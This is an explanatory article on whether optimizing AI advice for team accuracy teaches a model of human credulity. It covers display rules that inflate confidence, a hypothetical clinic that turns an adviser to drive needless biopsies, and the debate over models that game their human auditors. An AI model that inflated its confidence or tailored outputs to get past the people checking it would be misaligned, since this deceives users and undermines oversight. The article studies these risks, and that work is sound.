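# Does Optimizing AI Advice for Team Accuracy Build a General Model of Human Credulity?

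## AI advice, displayed confidence and team accuracy

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a dermatologist looks at a photograph of a mole, a program rates the mole malignant with 80% confidence, and the dermatologist decides whether to take a biopsy. Medicine, lending and criminal justice all use such tools or have considered them. Part of the reason for keeping a person in charge is legal. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert can bear legal and ethical responsibility and an algorithm cannot, and that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses.

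Until about 2020, engineers mostly trained AI advisers to be accurate on their own. Some researchers now tune them to improve the person's final decision, which means fitting the advice to how people react to it. This has raised the worry that a system that does this well may also learn how credulous people are, meaning how readily they follow advice further than its accuracy warrants.

### The advise-and-revise experiment

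Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and then keeps or revises the first answer. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. According to *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Sniezek and Buckley introduced it to study social influence in consultation, usually with an adviser the participant never meets. It has since become the standard design for studying AI advice too. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked participants for an answer before giving them the advice.

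In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had participants answer questions with a slider. For example, participants saw a photograph of an American city and placed a pointer between two candidate names, further from the middle the surer they were. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move their pointer. Each of the four tasks (dating paintings, naming cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes) had between 49 and 79 participants, who knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time. The "AI" advice was actually the average of an earlier group's answers. Participants changed their response on 35% to 56% of questions, depending on the task. Their accuracy rose on all four tasks, including from 63.7% to 75.5% on the paintings, but stayed below the advice's 80% on each.

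If a participant ends up agreeing with the AI, researchers need the participant's first answer to tell whether the advice changed anything or the two agreed from the start.

Displayed confidence is the probability, shown to the user beside an AI adviser's answer, that the answer is correct. It can differ from the AI's own estimate because a designer can apply a function, called the display rule, to that estimate before the user sees it.

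### Calibration, reliance and team accuracy

An adviser's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the adviser is right. An adviser that displays 80% confidence on a hundred questions is calibrated at that level if it gets eighty right, and overconfident if it gets sixty right. Calibration is different from skill. An adviser that answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin and displays 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its advice is useless.

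Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the advice. When the answer is a number, researchers measure how far the person moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, call this share "influence"; others call it the weight of advice. Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. When there are only two possible answers, reliance is whether the person switches to the advised one. In that case, over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice.

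Team accuracy is how often the person's final decision, made after seeing the advice, is correct. To illustrate Berger and colleagues' formula for it, suppose a person and an AI judge 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The person alone would get 70 right, the AI gets 80 right, their errors are independent, and the person never abandons an answer the AI agrees with. For cases where they disagree, the example uses rates that Berger and colleagues estimated from ten datasets, with about 41,000 decisions on skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, online reviews, news headlines and rearrests. In those disagreements, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was correct, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

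| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56 | 56 |
| right | wrong | 14 | 11 |
| wrong | right | 24 | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | 6 | 0 |
| | | 100 | 75 |

In symbols, with $p_H$ and $p_{AI}$ for the accuracy of the person and the AI, $H$ for the rate of adopting correct opposing advice and $F$ for the rate of adopting wrong opposing advice:

$$\text{team accuracy} = p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-F) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,H$$

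The team gets 75 cases right, more than the person alone and fewer than the AI alone. Most of the team's avoidable errors come from under-reliance. The person rejects 16 of the 24 pieces of advice that would have corrected a mistake, and accepts only 3 of the 14 that would have introduced one.

Team accuracy could rise because the person gets better at telling right advice from wrong, or because they adopt advice more often. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a standard statistical account of how well someone distinguishes two kinds of event and how ready they are to say yes. On their model, if a person starts adopting 60% of correct opposing advice without getting better at spotting errors, they will also adopt about 43% of wrong opposing advice. Team accuracy rises from 75% to 78% because the AI was the better judge to begin with, but over-reliance on wrong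 advice more than doubles. One of their datasets, on detecting fake hotel reviews, is a real case like this. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so taking more advice would have helped a good deal even if people judged it no better.

Researchers disagree on how to count the two errors. Under the older convention that Raees and Papangelis describe, any final answer that matches wrong advice is over-reliance, even if the person held it before the advice appeared. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed counting only cases in which the advice could have corrected or spoiled the first answer. Their two rates, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, correspond to the 34% and the 80% above. The hundred cases in the table include nine over-reliant decisions by the older count but three by the newer. Ten of the 22 studies use the older convention and ten the newer;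 the other two assess whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. Who took part also matters, and 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise and little at stake.

### Why the best adviser may not make the best team

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, gave the idea of optimizing for the team its usual form. Their user does not answer first. The user sees a recommendation with a confidence figure and either accepts it or solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs $\beta$, and solving the task costs $\lambda$ in effort. If the user solves correctly with probability $a$ and takes the displayed confidence $p$ at face value, accepting is worth $p-(1-p)\beta$ and solving is worth $a-(1-a)\beta-\lambda$. A rational user therefore accepts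 whenever

$$p \ge a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

If the user never errs, $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the threshold is 0.75. The user discards advice below it, so whether that advice was right makes no difference to the team.

Suppose two calibrated advisers each give advice on a hundred cases. The first displays 95% confidence on fifty and 73% on the other fifty, and the second displays 95% on seventy and 50% on thirty. The first is 84% accurate and the second 81.5%, yet the user's average payoff per case is 0.70 with the first and 0.78 with the second. The payoff is higher with the second because the user has good reason to accept its advice on more cases, which saves effort. The share of correct decisions is slightly lower, since this user would have solved every case correctly. Bansal and colleagues optimized a utility of this kind, in which team accuracy is only one component.

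Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers on two synthetic datasets and four real ones (two on credit, one on recidivism and one on deaths in hospital), once for accuracy and once for expected team utility. Training for expected utility raised it in ten of twelve comparisons, usually with some loss of accuracy. In one credit dataset, the retrained linear model became uncertain about every case, which left every decision to the user. But expected utility treats the classifier's confidence as its chance of being right. When they scored the actual decisions instead, utility fell in all eight comparisons on real data. Exhaustive search on simplified versions of the data showed that poor optimization did not fully explain the drop. The work shows that, in principle, the most accurate adviser can be the wrong one, but it had no human subjects, so it leaves open how much there is to gain with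 real people.

Real people depart from the rational user in several ways, and the best documented is that they discount advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two explanations, possibly both true: people anchor on their own first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Zonca and colleagues had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. In one of the two experiments, participants were told how good they and each adviser were, but they still gave too much weight to their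 own judgement, and they lost most with the better advisers.

People also tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* reports that a straight line fits this pattern well when probabilities are converted to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the line has a slope of 0.6 and perceived and true values match at 50% (figures chosen for illustration), readers treat a displayed 90% as about 79%. Probabilities near the middle of the scale are also harder to tell apart. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* gives the example that people find it easier to distinguish 0.99 from 1 than 0.50 from 0.51.

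Advice shown with moderate confidence therefore tends to have too little effect. In the slider experiments, the behavioural model that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted to their data predicted that people would revise more often when the advice was confident, and displaying more confidence than the advice warranted raised team accuracy. But people don't simply ignore weak figures. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* (2026), Ota, Ciston and colleagues showed 140 people, across five online experiments, sequences of predictions that each had a stated reliability. Participants leaned towards sources that were right 50% of the time as if they were moderately reliable, even though the instructions carefully explained that such sources are worthless on a two-way question. So a displayed figure can mislead by having too much effect at the bottom of the scale and too little higher up.

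Calibration can fall short even for someone who makes none of these mistakes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that for some distributions of data a rational decision maker can never decide optimally from calibrated confidence. Calibration is an average over cases, and the AI's accuracy may vary with how sure the person feels. Say an AI displays 80% on two hundred scans. It is right on 95 of the hundred where the doctor is unsure and on 65 of the hundred where the doctor feels certain. The 80% is correct on average but too low for the first hundred and too high for the second. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez showed that it is enough to calibrate the AI's confidence separately at each level of the person's own confidence, a form of what statisticians call multicalibration. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility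 of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a test with 703 people playing an online card game. Decisions were better where the AI's confidence was better aligned with the players' own, and adjusting the figures towards multicalibration improved both the alignment and the decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds a proof that perfect alignment also makes the best way of using the advice quicker to learn. Whoever makes the adjustment needs data on how sure people feel in different cases.

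In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) trained AI with a simulated user who is less ready to follow its advice. The user keeps to their own judgement when confident. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability that drops the more it contradicts them on matters where they feel confident. The AI models were image classifiers trained on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds, and the users were simulated from 4,644 human labels. The classifier trained for its own accuracy was right 69.9% of the time alone and 69.1% with its user. The one trained for team accuracy was right only 65.0% of the time alone, but 70.9% with its user. The simulated users alone were right 65.1% of the time. The team's 1.8-point gain depends on real people behaving like the simulated ones, and Amin and colleagues hold that optimizing the team depends critically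 on an accurate model of how people use recommendations. Bansal and colleagues specified their user's behaviour by hand, but hoped in time to learn "rich (and individualized) models of human behavior".

A system rewarded for a person's final decision, and left to find out what works, might learn a response model that predicts what someone will decide after seeing a given piece of advice. The model would be general if it still worked when the task, the person, the channel of influence or the intended belief changed, and it would then capture people's credulity, among other things. Skeptics can object that the system learns something narrower, perhaps only how far to raise or lower a number. They can also argue that its knowledge is tied to the task, so that what works on people sorting photographs of dogs doesn't show how to influence their choice of a loan. A third objection is that the knowledge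 stays in the interface layer, which decides how to present an answer, and never reaches the part of the system that produces the answers.

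## The argument, step by step, and its first critics

People who expect a tuned adviser to learn how to move its users rely on an argument with five steps:

1. The system's reward depends on what the person does after seeing the advice.
2. To score well, the system has to predict how the person will respond to different advice.
3. Those predictions hold regardless of why anyone wants the response.
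4. A benevolent goal determines which response the system aims for, and leaves its knowledge of people in place.
5. So the system acquires a dual-use competence, an ability that serves harmful ends as well as helpful ones.

Suppose a dermatologist has judged a mole benign, and the AI puts the chance that it is malignant at 70%. The system has learned from earlier cases that this dermatologist switches to "malignant" a quarter of the time when it displays 70% and half the time when it displays 90%. "Benign" has a 30% chance of being right and "malignant" a 70% chance, so the final decision is right 40% of the time if the system displays its real estimate and 50% if it displays 90%. A system rewarded for team accuracy therefore learns to display 90%. Now suppose the clinic earns money on biopsies, and its owner sets the system to produce as many "malignant" decisions as possible. The system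 needs no new information about the dermatologist to do this. It can display "malignant, 90%" for moles it rates almost certainly harmless, and if the switching rates stay the same, half of the dermatologist's "benign" verdicts on them will turn into biopsies.

In symbols, let $q(d\mid x,a)$ be the response model, the probability that the person decides $d$ on case $x$ after seeing advice $a$, and let $p(y\mid x)$ be the AI's own probability that the correct answer is $y$. The helpful system chooses the advice that maximizes

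$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,q(y\mid x,a),$$

and the clinic's version chooses the advice that maximizes $q(t\mid x,a)$ for a fixed target $t$. The same $q$ appears in both.

### Where the argument could fail

The argument's first step doesn't apply to an adviser trained only for its own accuracy, because nothing the person does affects its reward. Less obviously, the argument also doesn't apply to some advisers trained for team accuracy. Bansal and colleagues computed their classifiers' reward from an assumed rational user, so the classifiers could learn nothing about people's reactions that the researchers hadn't already written into the formula.

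A system may also improve people's decisions without predicting their reactions. The simplest way is to give better advice. Take the earlier example of a person who gets 70 of 100 cases right alone and 75 with an AI that is 80% accurate. If the AI's accuracy rises to 90% and the person switches exactly as often as before, the team gets 78 right, the same as in the earlier case where the person became more willing to accept all opposing advice, right or wrong. A crude rule can also work. A designer who adds ten points to every displayed figure, finds that decisions improve and keeps the change has a useful display rule without having predicted how any particular user will react. Theorems on when a successful agent must contain a model are relevant to how widely such improvements are possible without one.

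The claim that predictions hold regardless of motive is true as long as the person reacts only to what is on the screen, but not once they learn the motive. A dermatologist who hears that the clinic earns money per biopsy will discount the advice, and one who sees the laboratory results may work out the motive unaided. Even if nobody suspects anything, the data can bias the predictions. An adviser built to be right mostly recommends right answers, and a person looking at a malignant mole usually has some evidence of their own that supports the correct advice. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people adopted opposing advice more often when it was correct than when it was wrong. Switching rates learned from good advice will therefore tend to overstate how easily the same people accept bad advice.

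Whether a system built for a benevolent goal retains reusable knowledge of how people respond to advice depends on its design. If one component predicts responses and another searches for the advice that produces the target decision, changing the target is trivial. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, built a separate response model for each of four tasks and used these models to pursue both helpful and harmful targets. A system trained end to end may have no component that predicts responses. It could learn which figure to display for each kind of case and keep only the one that worked best, with no record of what the person would have done on seeing another. Someone who wanted it to produce wrong decisions would have to collect responses and retrain it.

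### Knowing where people err and knowing when they give way

A response model can contain two sorts of information. One is where people go wrong on the task, for example which melanomas dermatologists tend to miss. The other is when people give way to advice. For a question with two answers, where the AI recommends $a$ and nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with, the two separate neatly:

$$P(\text{final}=a) = P(\text{first}=a) + P(\text{first}\neq a)\,s(x,a).$$

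The person's first answer doesn't depend on the AI, so only $s$, the rate of switching to the advice, bears on credulity. Even a high $s$ doesn't necessarily indicate credulity, because it is sensible to nearly always defer to an adviser that is nearly always right.

You can usually tell from the training data what kind of information a system could have learned. A system trained on first answers from people working alone, without advice, can learn to be most accurate where people are least accurate. This may raise team accuracy a good deal, but it teaches the system nothing about persuasion. To learn switching rates, the system needs records of people who saw advice, and to learn the effect of changing the display, it needs cases in which the display varied and little else did.

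Knowledge of people's errors can also do harm. A forger who knew which fake hotel reviews people believed could write more like them, but still wouldn't know what those people would accept on an adviser's word. The two kinds of knowledge probably also differ in how well they apply to other settings. Knowing which melanomas doctors miss is no use in a bank, because it is mostly knowledge about melanomas. But how much someone's judgement shifts when a screen shows 90% confidence could be a fact about the person, so it might matter a great deal in a bank.

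### Competence and disposition

The argument's conclusion is about a system's competence (what it is able to do), not its disposition (what it tends to do). In the mole example, the helpful system and the clinic's version have the same knowledge of the dermatologist, but the first tends to bring about correct decisions and the second tends to bring about biopsies. A defender who points out that a tuned adviser has never misled anyone is describing its disposition, which the clinic's owner could change.

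Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured something close to this distinction in Google DeepMind's language model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants rated their belief on a question from 0 to 100, then either talked with the model for at least five turns or, in the control group, turned over information cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Participants then rated their belief again and had the chance to act on it, first by committing in principle and then with money. The researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative techniques on some participants, while for others they gave it a covert goal and told it not to deceive.

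The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A low rate of manipulative attempts is therefore poor evidence that a system would fail if told to manipulate people. The study is only a rough guide to skill at manipulation, because it counts every change of mind as a success, including those caused by good arguments.

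The same researchers define manipulation by its process, so influence is manipulative when it deliberately circumvents a person's capacity to reason, for instance by misrepresenting information. They hold that this is a harm even when the outcome is good. On that definition, displaying 90% when the real estimate is 70% is at least a candidate for manipulation, even though it improves the dermatologist's decision. Some inflation can be defended, however. With the flattened reading of probabilities described earlier (a slope of 0.6 in log-odds), a person reads a displayed 80% as about 70%. A system could use this knowledge to inform the person, by displaying 80%, or to push them above the real estimate, by displaying 90%, which they would read as 79%.

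### Four directions of generality

The five steps establish at most that someone can change the target, not that the competence is general. A model is general across targets if it still predicts well when aimed at decisions it was never tuned to bring about. It is general across tasks if what it learned from moles holds for loans, and across people if it predicts users who contributed no data. It can also be general across channels of influence. A system that has learned how people respond to a percentage may or may not be able to predict how they respond to a written explanation, a confident tone or the order in which options appear.

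A skeptic can therefore accept every step of the argument and still hold that the system has learned only how to mislead dermatologists about moles by showing them a number. A system could also generalize in some directions but not others. If most people flatten probabilities in much the same way, a rule that counteracts the flattening could serve many tasks and many users, and an exaggerated version of it could mislead just as many, but only through the probabilities it displays. Evidence on conversation suggests caution about generalizing across tasks and users too. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model's manipulation differed between domains and between countries, and concluded that results from one region may not generalize to another.

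### *Thoughts on Human Models*

*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, raised an early form of the worry a year before Bansal and colleagues' paper. Kumar and Garrabrant worked at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they assumed a system with broad abilities. By human models they meant models learned from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, behaviour or approval, as well as models that imitate human thinking. In their account, human models capture the procedures people use to judge an outcome, such as whether it looks good to them in the time they have, which they distinguished from what people would want on reflection.

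Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AGI that designs a city's transit system. Before anyone builds the transit system, the developers test the AGI on made-up cities and examine its designs, which come with arguments and supporting figures. If the AGI has information about transit but little about people, a design that looks good is probably good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AGI has tailored it to the people judging it. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits, and say that a human model raises the mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another) between the AGI's outputs and the human judgement that is supposed to check them.

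As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all candidate designs are good and the judges approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design is good 90% of the time. If the AGI has learned enough about the judges to get 60% of its bad designs past them, an approved design is good only 60% of the time, even though the judges are as careful as before.

Even when a system has no human model, developers who repeatedly reject flawed designs, adjust the system and try again are selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when people intervene, whereas a system with a human model can optimize against the judges every time it produces an output.

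In AI-assisted decision making, the person serves as the audit: the dermatologist is there to catch the AI's mistakes. A system tuned on the dermatologist's reactions contains information about how that check works. In the transit example, the developers had only their own judgement to go by, with no independent measure of whether a design was good. By contrast, a system tuned for team accuracy usually gets its reward from the correct answer, such as a biopsy result, so it loses reward when the dermatologist accepts bad advice. The audit problem should be worst where no such result is available and the system is trained only on whether the person accepted the advice. Even with good outcome data, a hospital would be wrong to count the dermatologist's agreement as independent confirmation of the AI's advice if engineers had tuned the AI to win that agreement.

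Their other main argument concerns bugs. Developers may implement a sound design badly, and then it matters what the faulty system knows. A psychological model of people would help it to predict their mistakes, find loopholes they had overlooked and anticipate their reactions. Kumar and Garrabrant come closest to anticipating the five steps when they write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A small change to a system that has accurate models of people could turn it into one that uses them to manipulate people. They also imagined an error that reversed the sign of the objective. A reader of the essay pointed to a real case, in which OpenAI had reported that a coding mistake reversed the reward while it was training a language model on human ratings. The model went on producing fluent text, but the text was sexually explicit, which raters had been told to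 score lowest. What the model had learned about people's judgements from the ratings served the opposite goal without any further data about people.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their case as decisive. They accepted that a system without human models is hard to use, since people have to tell it what they want, and that even a puzzle carries some information about whoever devised it. They recommended only that more research be done on safe systems without human models, alongside the existing work.

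### The police database and other replies

One commenter on the essay called the claim about closeness "magical thinking" and offered an analogy. To save detectives' time, a data scientist at a police department fits a logistic regression to the crime database to predict which cases will ever be solved. The commenter asked whether anyone should stop her because the regression is too close in design space to a system that tries to commit the perfect crime.

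The regression will clearly never rob anyone, so the analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a predictive model tends to turn into an agent with bad aims. It is a weaker answer to the five steps. A burglar who got hold of the regression would learn something useful about which crimes go unsolved, so the knowledge is still dual-use. But the database only shows which features accompany unsolved crimes, and copying those features may not make a crime harder to solve. A tuned adviser, by contrast, already acts on people through the advice they read, and if it has tried different displays on similar cases, it has also learned what changing the display does.

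Another reply, a longer comment under the essay, described the developers' task as picking out the behaviour they want from an enormous space of possible behaviours, where each bit of information about what people want halves the space. It argued that the most useful systems will be those that take in and correctly interpret the most bits, and that by then they will understand people well enough to model them. Avoiding human models would therefore limit performance, which developers under competitive pressure won't accept. The same reasoning applies to advisers on a small scale. A designer who refuses to use any data on how people respond gives up whatever gains in team accuracy depend on it.

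### Garrabrant and Shah in 2021

Garrabrant discussed the disagreement with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had been skeptical of the essay, on 28 February 2021. Bensinger (2021), in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, published an edited transcript that August. By the time of the conversation, Garrabrant had changed his account of what "close" means. He still thought a system that models people might slide into manipulating them, but his main concern was now whether anyone inspecting the system could tell modelling from manipulation. He said that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that was trying to manipulate its overseer from one that was modelling the overseer for legitimate reasons. He therefore thought it safest to draw the line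 between physics and people, and to forbid all reasoning about people.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder when the intended behaviour resembles manipulation. He proposed rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10, and argued that the rating depends mostly on the system's task. A physics system would learn little about people and a marketing system would learn a great deal, however they were trained.

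Garrabrant objected that human oversight teaches a system about humans even when the task has nothing to do with them. Shah restated the point in a form they both accepted. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, because whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on who evaluates it. Feedback on how the system reached its results depends on human judgement about good reasoning, so a system trained on it will pick up information about the people who give it. Shah guessed that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system tenfold, a figure he admitted he made up, and that for sales or marketing it would add about 1%. Later in the conversation, he said he had not appreciated this point beforehand.

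The point weakens both positions, because it means that overseers cannot watch a system's reasoning closely and also keep it from learning about people. In a summary posted under the transcript, Shah treated this as the main argument against avoiding human models, because avoiding them would rule out a kind of oversight that might greatly improve safety. Garrabrant concluded that the two approaches carry different risks. A system that learns to reason without human guidance may reason in ways that nobody understands, and one that learns from human guidance may become impossible to check for manipulation. He did not claim to know which risk was worse.

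Garrabrant and Shah ended up agreeing more about the facts than about what to do. Garrabrant wanted researchers to pursue both approaches, partly because so few were working on avoiding human models. Shah had become slightly more interested in the idea but still would not have put resources into it, and thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He also worried that a much more capable physics system seeking more resources would have reason to study the people who controlled them, and might learn quickly. Both agreed that it would be better to steer AI towards physics and engineering than towards sales and marketing.

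An adviser that recognises melanomas would sit low on Shah's scale if its developers trained it only on biopsy results. Training it on the dermatologist's final decisions moves it up, because the dermatologist's reactions become part of the task. How far it moves depends on how many reactions it is trained on and how freely it can vary the advice. Garrabrant's problem of inspection is manageable for a simple display rule, because an inspector can plot the displayed figure against the AI's own confidence. A curve that turns 70% into 90% could come from the helpful system or from the clinic's, but only the clinic's would also show "malignant, 90%" for a mole that the AI rates 5% likely to be malignant. An inspector can't draw such a curve for a large neural network that writes its advice in sentences.

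## Learning how people respond to advice and adjusting the displayed confidence

The slider experiment described earlier was the first stage of a larger study. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the experiment's data to train a model of how people respond to advice, used that model to find a display rule that would improve people's decisions, and then tested the rule on new participants. The study is useful for examining what a tuned adviser learns about people because the researchers published the model's inputs, the form of the rule and the data.

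### Recording how people react

The four tasks produced 7,871 pairs of first and final answers. The tasks and the method of making the advice from pooled human answers came from *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021).

They also shifted the advice at random. Participants saw it unchanged half the time, moved closer to the correct answer by 20% of the slider's width a quarter of the time, and moved the same distance further away a quarter of the time. The researchers did this partly to bring the advice's accuracy down to the 80% or less promised in the instructions. The shifts also meant that different people saw different displayed confidence for the same painting, which is necessary for learning the effect of the display. Without them, the most confident advice would have appeared mostly on the easiest questions, and it would have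 been hard to tell whether people were reacting to the displayed confidence or to the question.

### A response model in two stages

The response model divides a person's reaction to advice into two stages. In the activation stage, the person either uses the advice or leaves the slider where it was. In the integration stage, a person who uses the advice decides how far to move the slider and in which direction. In the 2021 study, any movement wider than the slider's knob (3.5% of the bar) counted as activation, so someone who goes from 60% to 70% sure of the same answer counts as activated even though their answer hasn't changed.

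An experiment on labels motivated the two stages. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues gave everyone the same advice but told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from people. On the paintings, participants used "AI" advice 52% of the time and "human" advice 46% of the time. On sarcasm, where most of them expected people to do better than an AI, the order reversed, with 34% for "AI" advice and 40% for "human" advice. Among participants who changed their answers, the researchers found no significant difference in the size of the change, so the label seemed to affect only whether people used the advice.

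In the 2022 study, each stage is a small neural network with about 600 weights. Both networks take the same 12 inputs:

| Inputs | What they record |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | the person's confidence in the first answer; the advice's confidence; whether the two agree; each confidence multiplied by the agreement |
| 6 | the person's view on whether the AI or an average person does better on this task |
| 7–10, 12 | age, sex, programming experience, self-rated social position, education |
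| 11 | how much the person uses AI in daily life |

The model's inputs include neither the task nor anything about the question. It therefore makes the same prediction for two participants who are equally sure of their first answers, see equally confident advice and have the same background and opinions, even if one is looking at a baroque painting and the other at a census record. Input 6 reflects the task only slightly, since people had lower expectations of AI for sarcasm than for the other tasks.

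The first answer is also an input, so the model doesn't have to predict where people go wrong. It learns only how they react to advice, which is the knowledge that bears on credulity. The data are public, so other people could train a similar model. AIMS's *HAIID*, the Stanford lab page that hosts the data, lists responses from 1,126 people across the four tasks and a fifth on skin lesions.

The activation network had an AUC above 0.81 on participants it had not been trained on. Given one case where someone moved the pointer and one where someone didn't, it assigns the first a higher probability of movement about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The integration network, tested only on people who moved the pointer, had an $R^2$ of 0.73, so it accounted for 73% of the variation in how far they moved it. Its typical error was 0.25 on a slider that runs from −1 to 1.

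Those scores are respectable, but they are weak evidence of how well the model predicts the effect of changing the display. Much of what makes people predictable is outside the designer's control. In the simpler regressions that Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues fitted to the earlier data, an increase of one standard deviation in the person's own confidence cut the odds of activation by about 44%, while the same increase in the advice's confidence raised them by only about 24%. Once people decided to move, the advice's confidence had very little effect on the distance, which depended most on whether the advice agreed with them. The slider itself probably explains part of this, because agreement tends to push the pointer outwards, disagreement pulls it back, and someone already at the end can't move any further out.

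The model also leaves out the adviser's claimed accuracy, which changes how much the displayed confidence matters. In a separate test on the paintings, the 2021 researchers told different groups that the same advice was 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. The effect of the advice's confidence on activation shrank as the claimed accuracy rose (coefficients of 0.196, 0.156 and 0.088), and in the 95% group it was no longer statistically significant. People who think an adviser is nearly always right apparently pay less attention to how sure it is on a particular question. Everyone in the 2022 training data had been told a figure of about 80%, so a response model trained on them cannot account for this effect, and its predictions could be wrong if the instructions gave a different figure.

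### The display rule and its two parameters

Having trained the response model, Vodrahalli and colleagues looked for a display rule. Let $A$ be the log-odds of the original advice, so that $A=0$ is 50% and the sign of $A$ says which of the two answers the advice favours. The rule displays the probability

$$g(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}},\qquad \alpha,\beta\ge 0.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the user sees the adviser's original confidence. Raising $\alpha$ makes the displayed confidence rise faster as the adviser's own confidence rises. Raising $\beta$ raises the minimum displayed confidence, so with $\beta=1$ no advice appears with less than 73% confidence, however unsure the adviser is. Neither parameter can be negative, so the rule never switches the recommendation to the other answer.

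The two parameters do quite different things to weak advice, as these figures (chosen for illustration) show:

| Original confidence | Displayed with $\alpha=1.67$, $\beta=0$ | Displayed with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 74% |
| 60% | 66% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% |

The middle column exactly corrects for a reader who flattens probabilities with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, because such a reader ends up believing the original figure. The right-hand column can't be defended that way, since no reader needs to see 74% to understand a figure of 51%.

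The fitted rule had a large $\beta$. Its curve jumps at the midpoint, so advice that is barely better than a coin toss is still shown with fairly high confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues take this to mean that advice doesn't help people until its confidence reaches a certain level. They also describe the adjustment as a nudge that helps people understand what a figure like 0.7 means. The large $\beta$ fits the first description better, since showing higher confidence is a way of getting people to listen.

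To choose the parameters, the researchers froze the response model, so that nothing in it could change any more, and passed every piece of advice in the data through $g$ and then through the model. For each case $i$ the model returned a probability $p_i$ that the person would be activated and a prediction $\hat r_i$ of where they would end up if so. With $r_i$ for the person's first response and $y_i$ for the correct answer, the best parameters minimize

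$$\sum_i \Big[(1-p_i)\,L(r_i,y_i)+p_i\,L(\hat r_i,y_i)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the logarithmic loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the person gives to the correct answer. Gradient descent then adjusted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and left everything else alone. The correct answer enters only at this step. The response model had no use for it.

A made-up example shows why the search favours exaggeration. A participant gives the recommended answer a 40% chance. The response model predicts that displaying 70% has a 50% chance of moving this person to 55%, and that displaying 85% has a 60% chance of moving them to 65%. If the advice is right, displaying 85% instead of 70% lowers the expected loss from 0.76 to 0.62. If it is wrong, the expected loss rises from 0.65 to 0.83. Displaying 85% is therefore better whenever advice of this sort is right more than about 58% of the time. Advice with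 a perfectly calibrated confidence of 70% is right 70% of the time, so the search will overstate the adviser's confidence.

The choice of loss also matters. When someone goes from 60% to 90% sure of a correct answer, their decision is no better, but the loss falls from 0.51 to 0.11. The rule therefore gets credit for making people surer when they are right, as well as for any wrong answers it changes.

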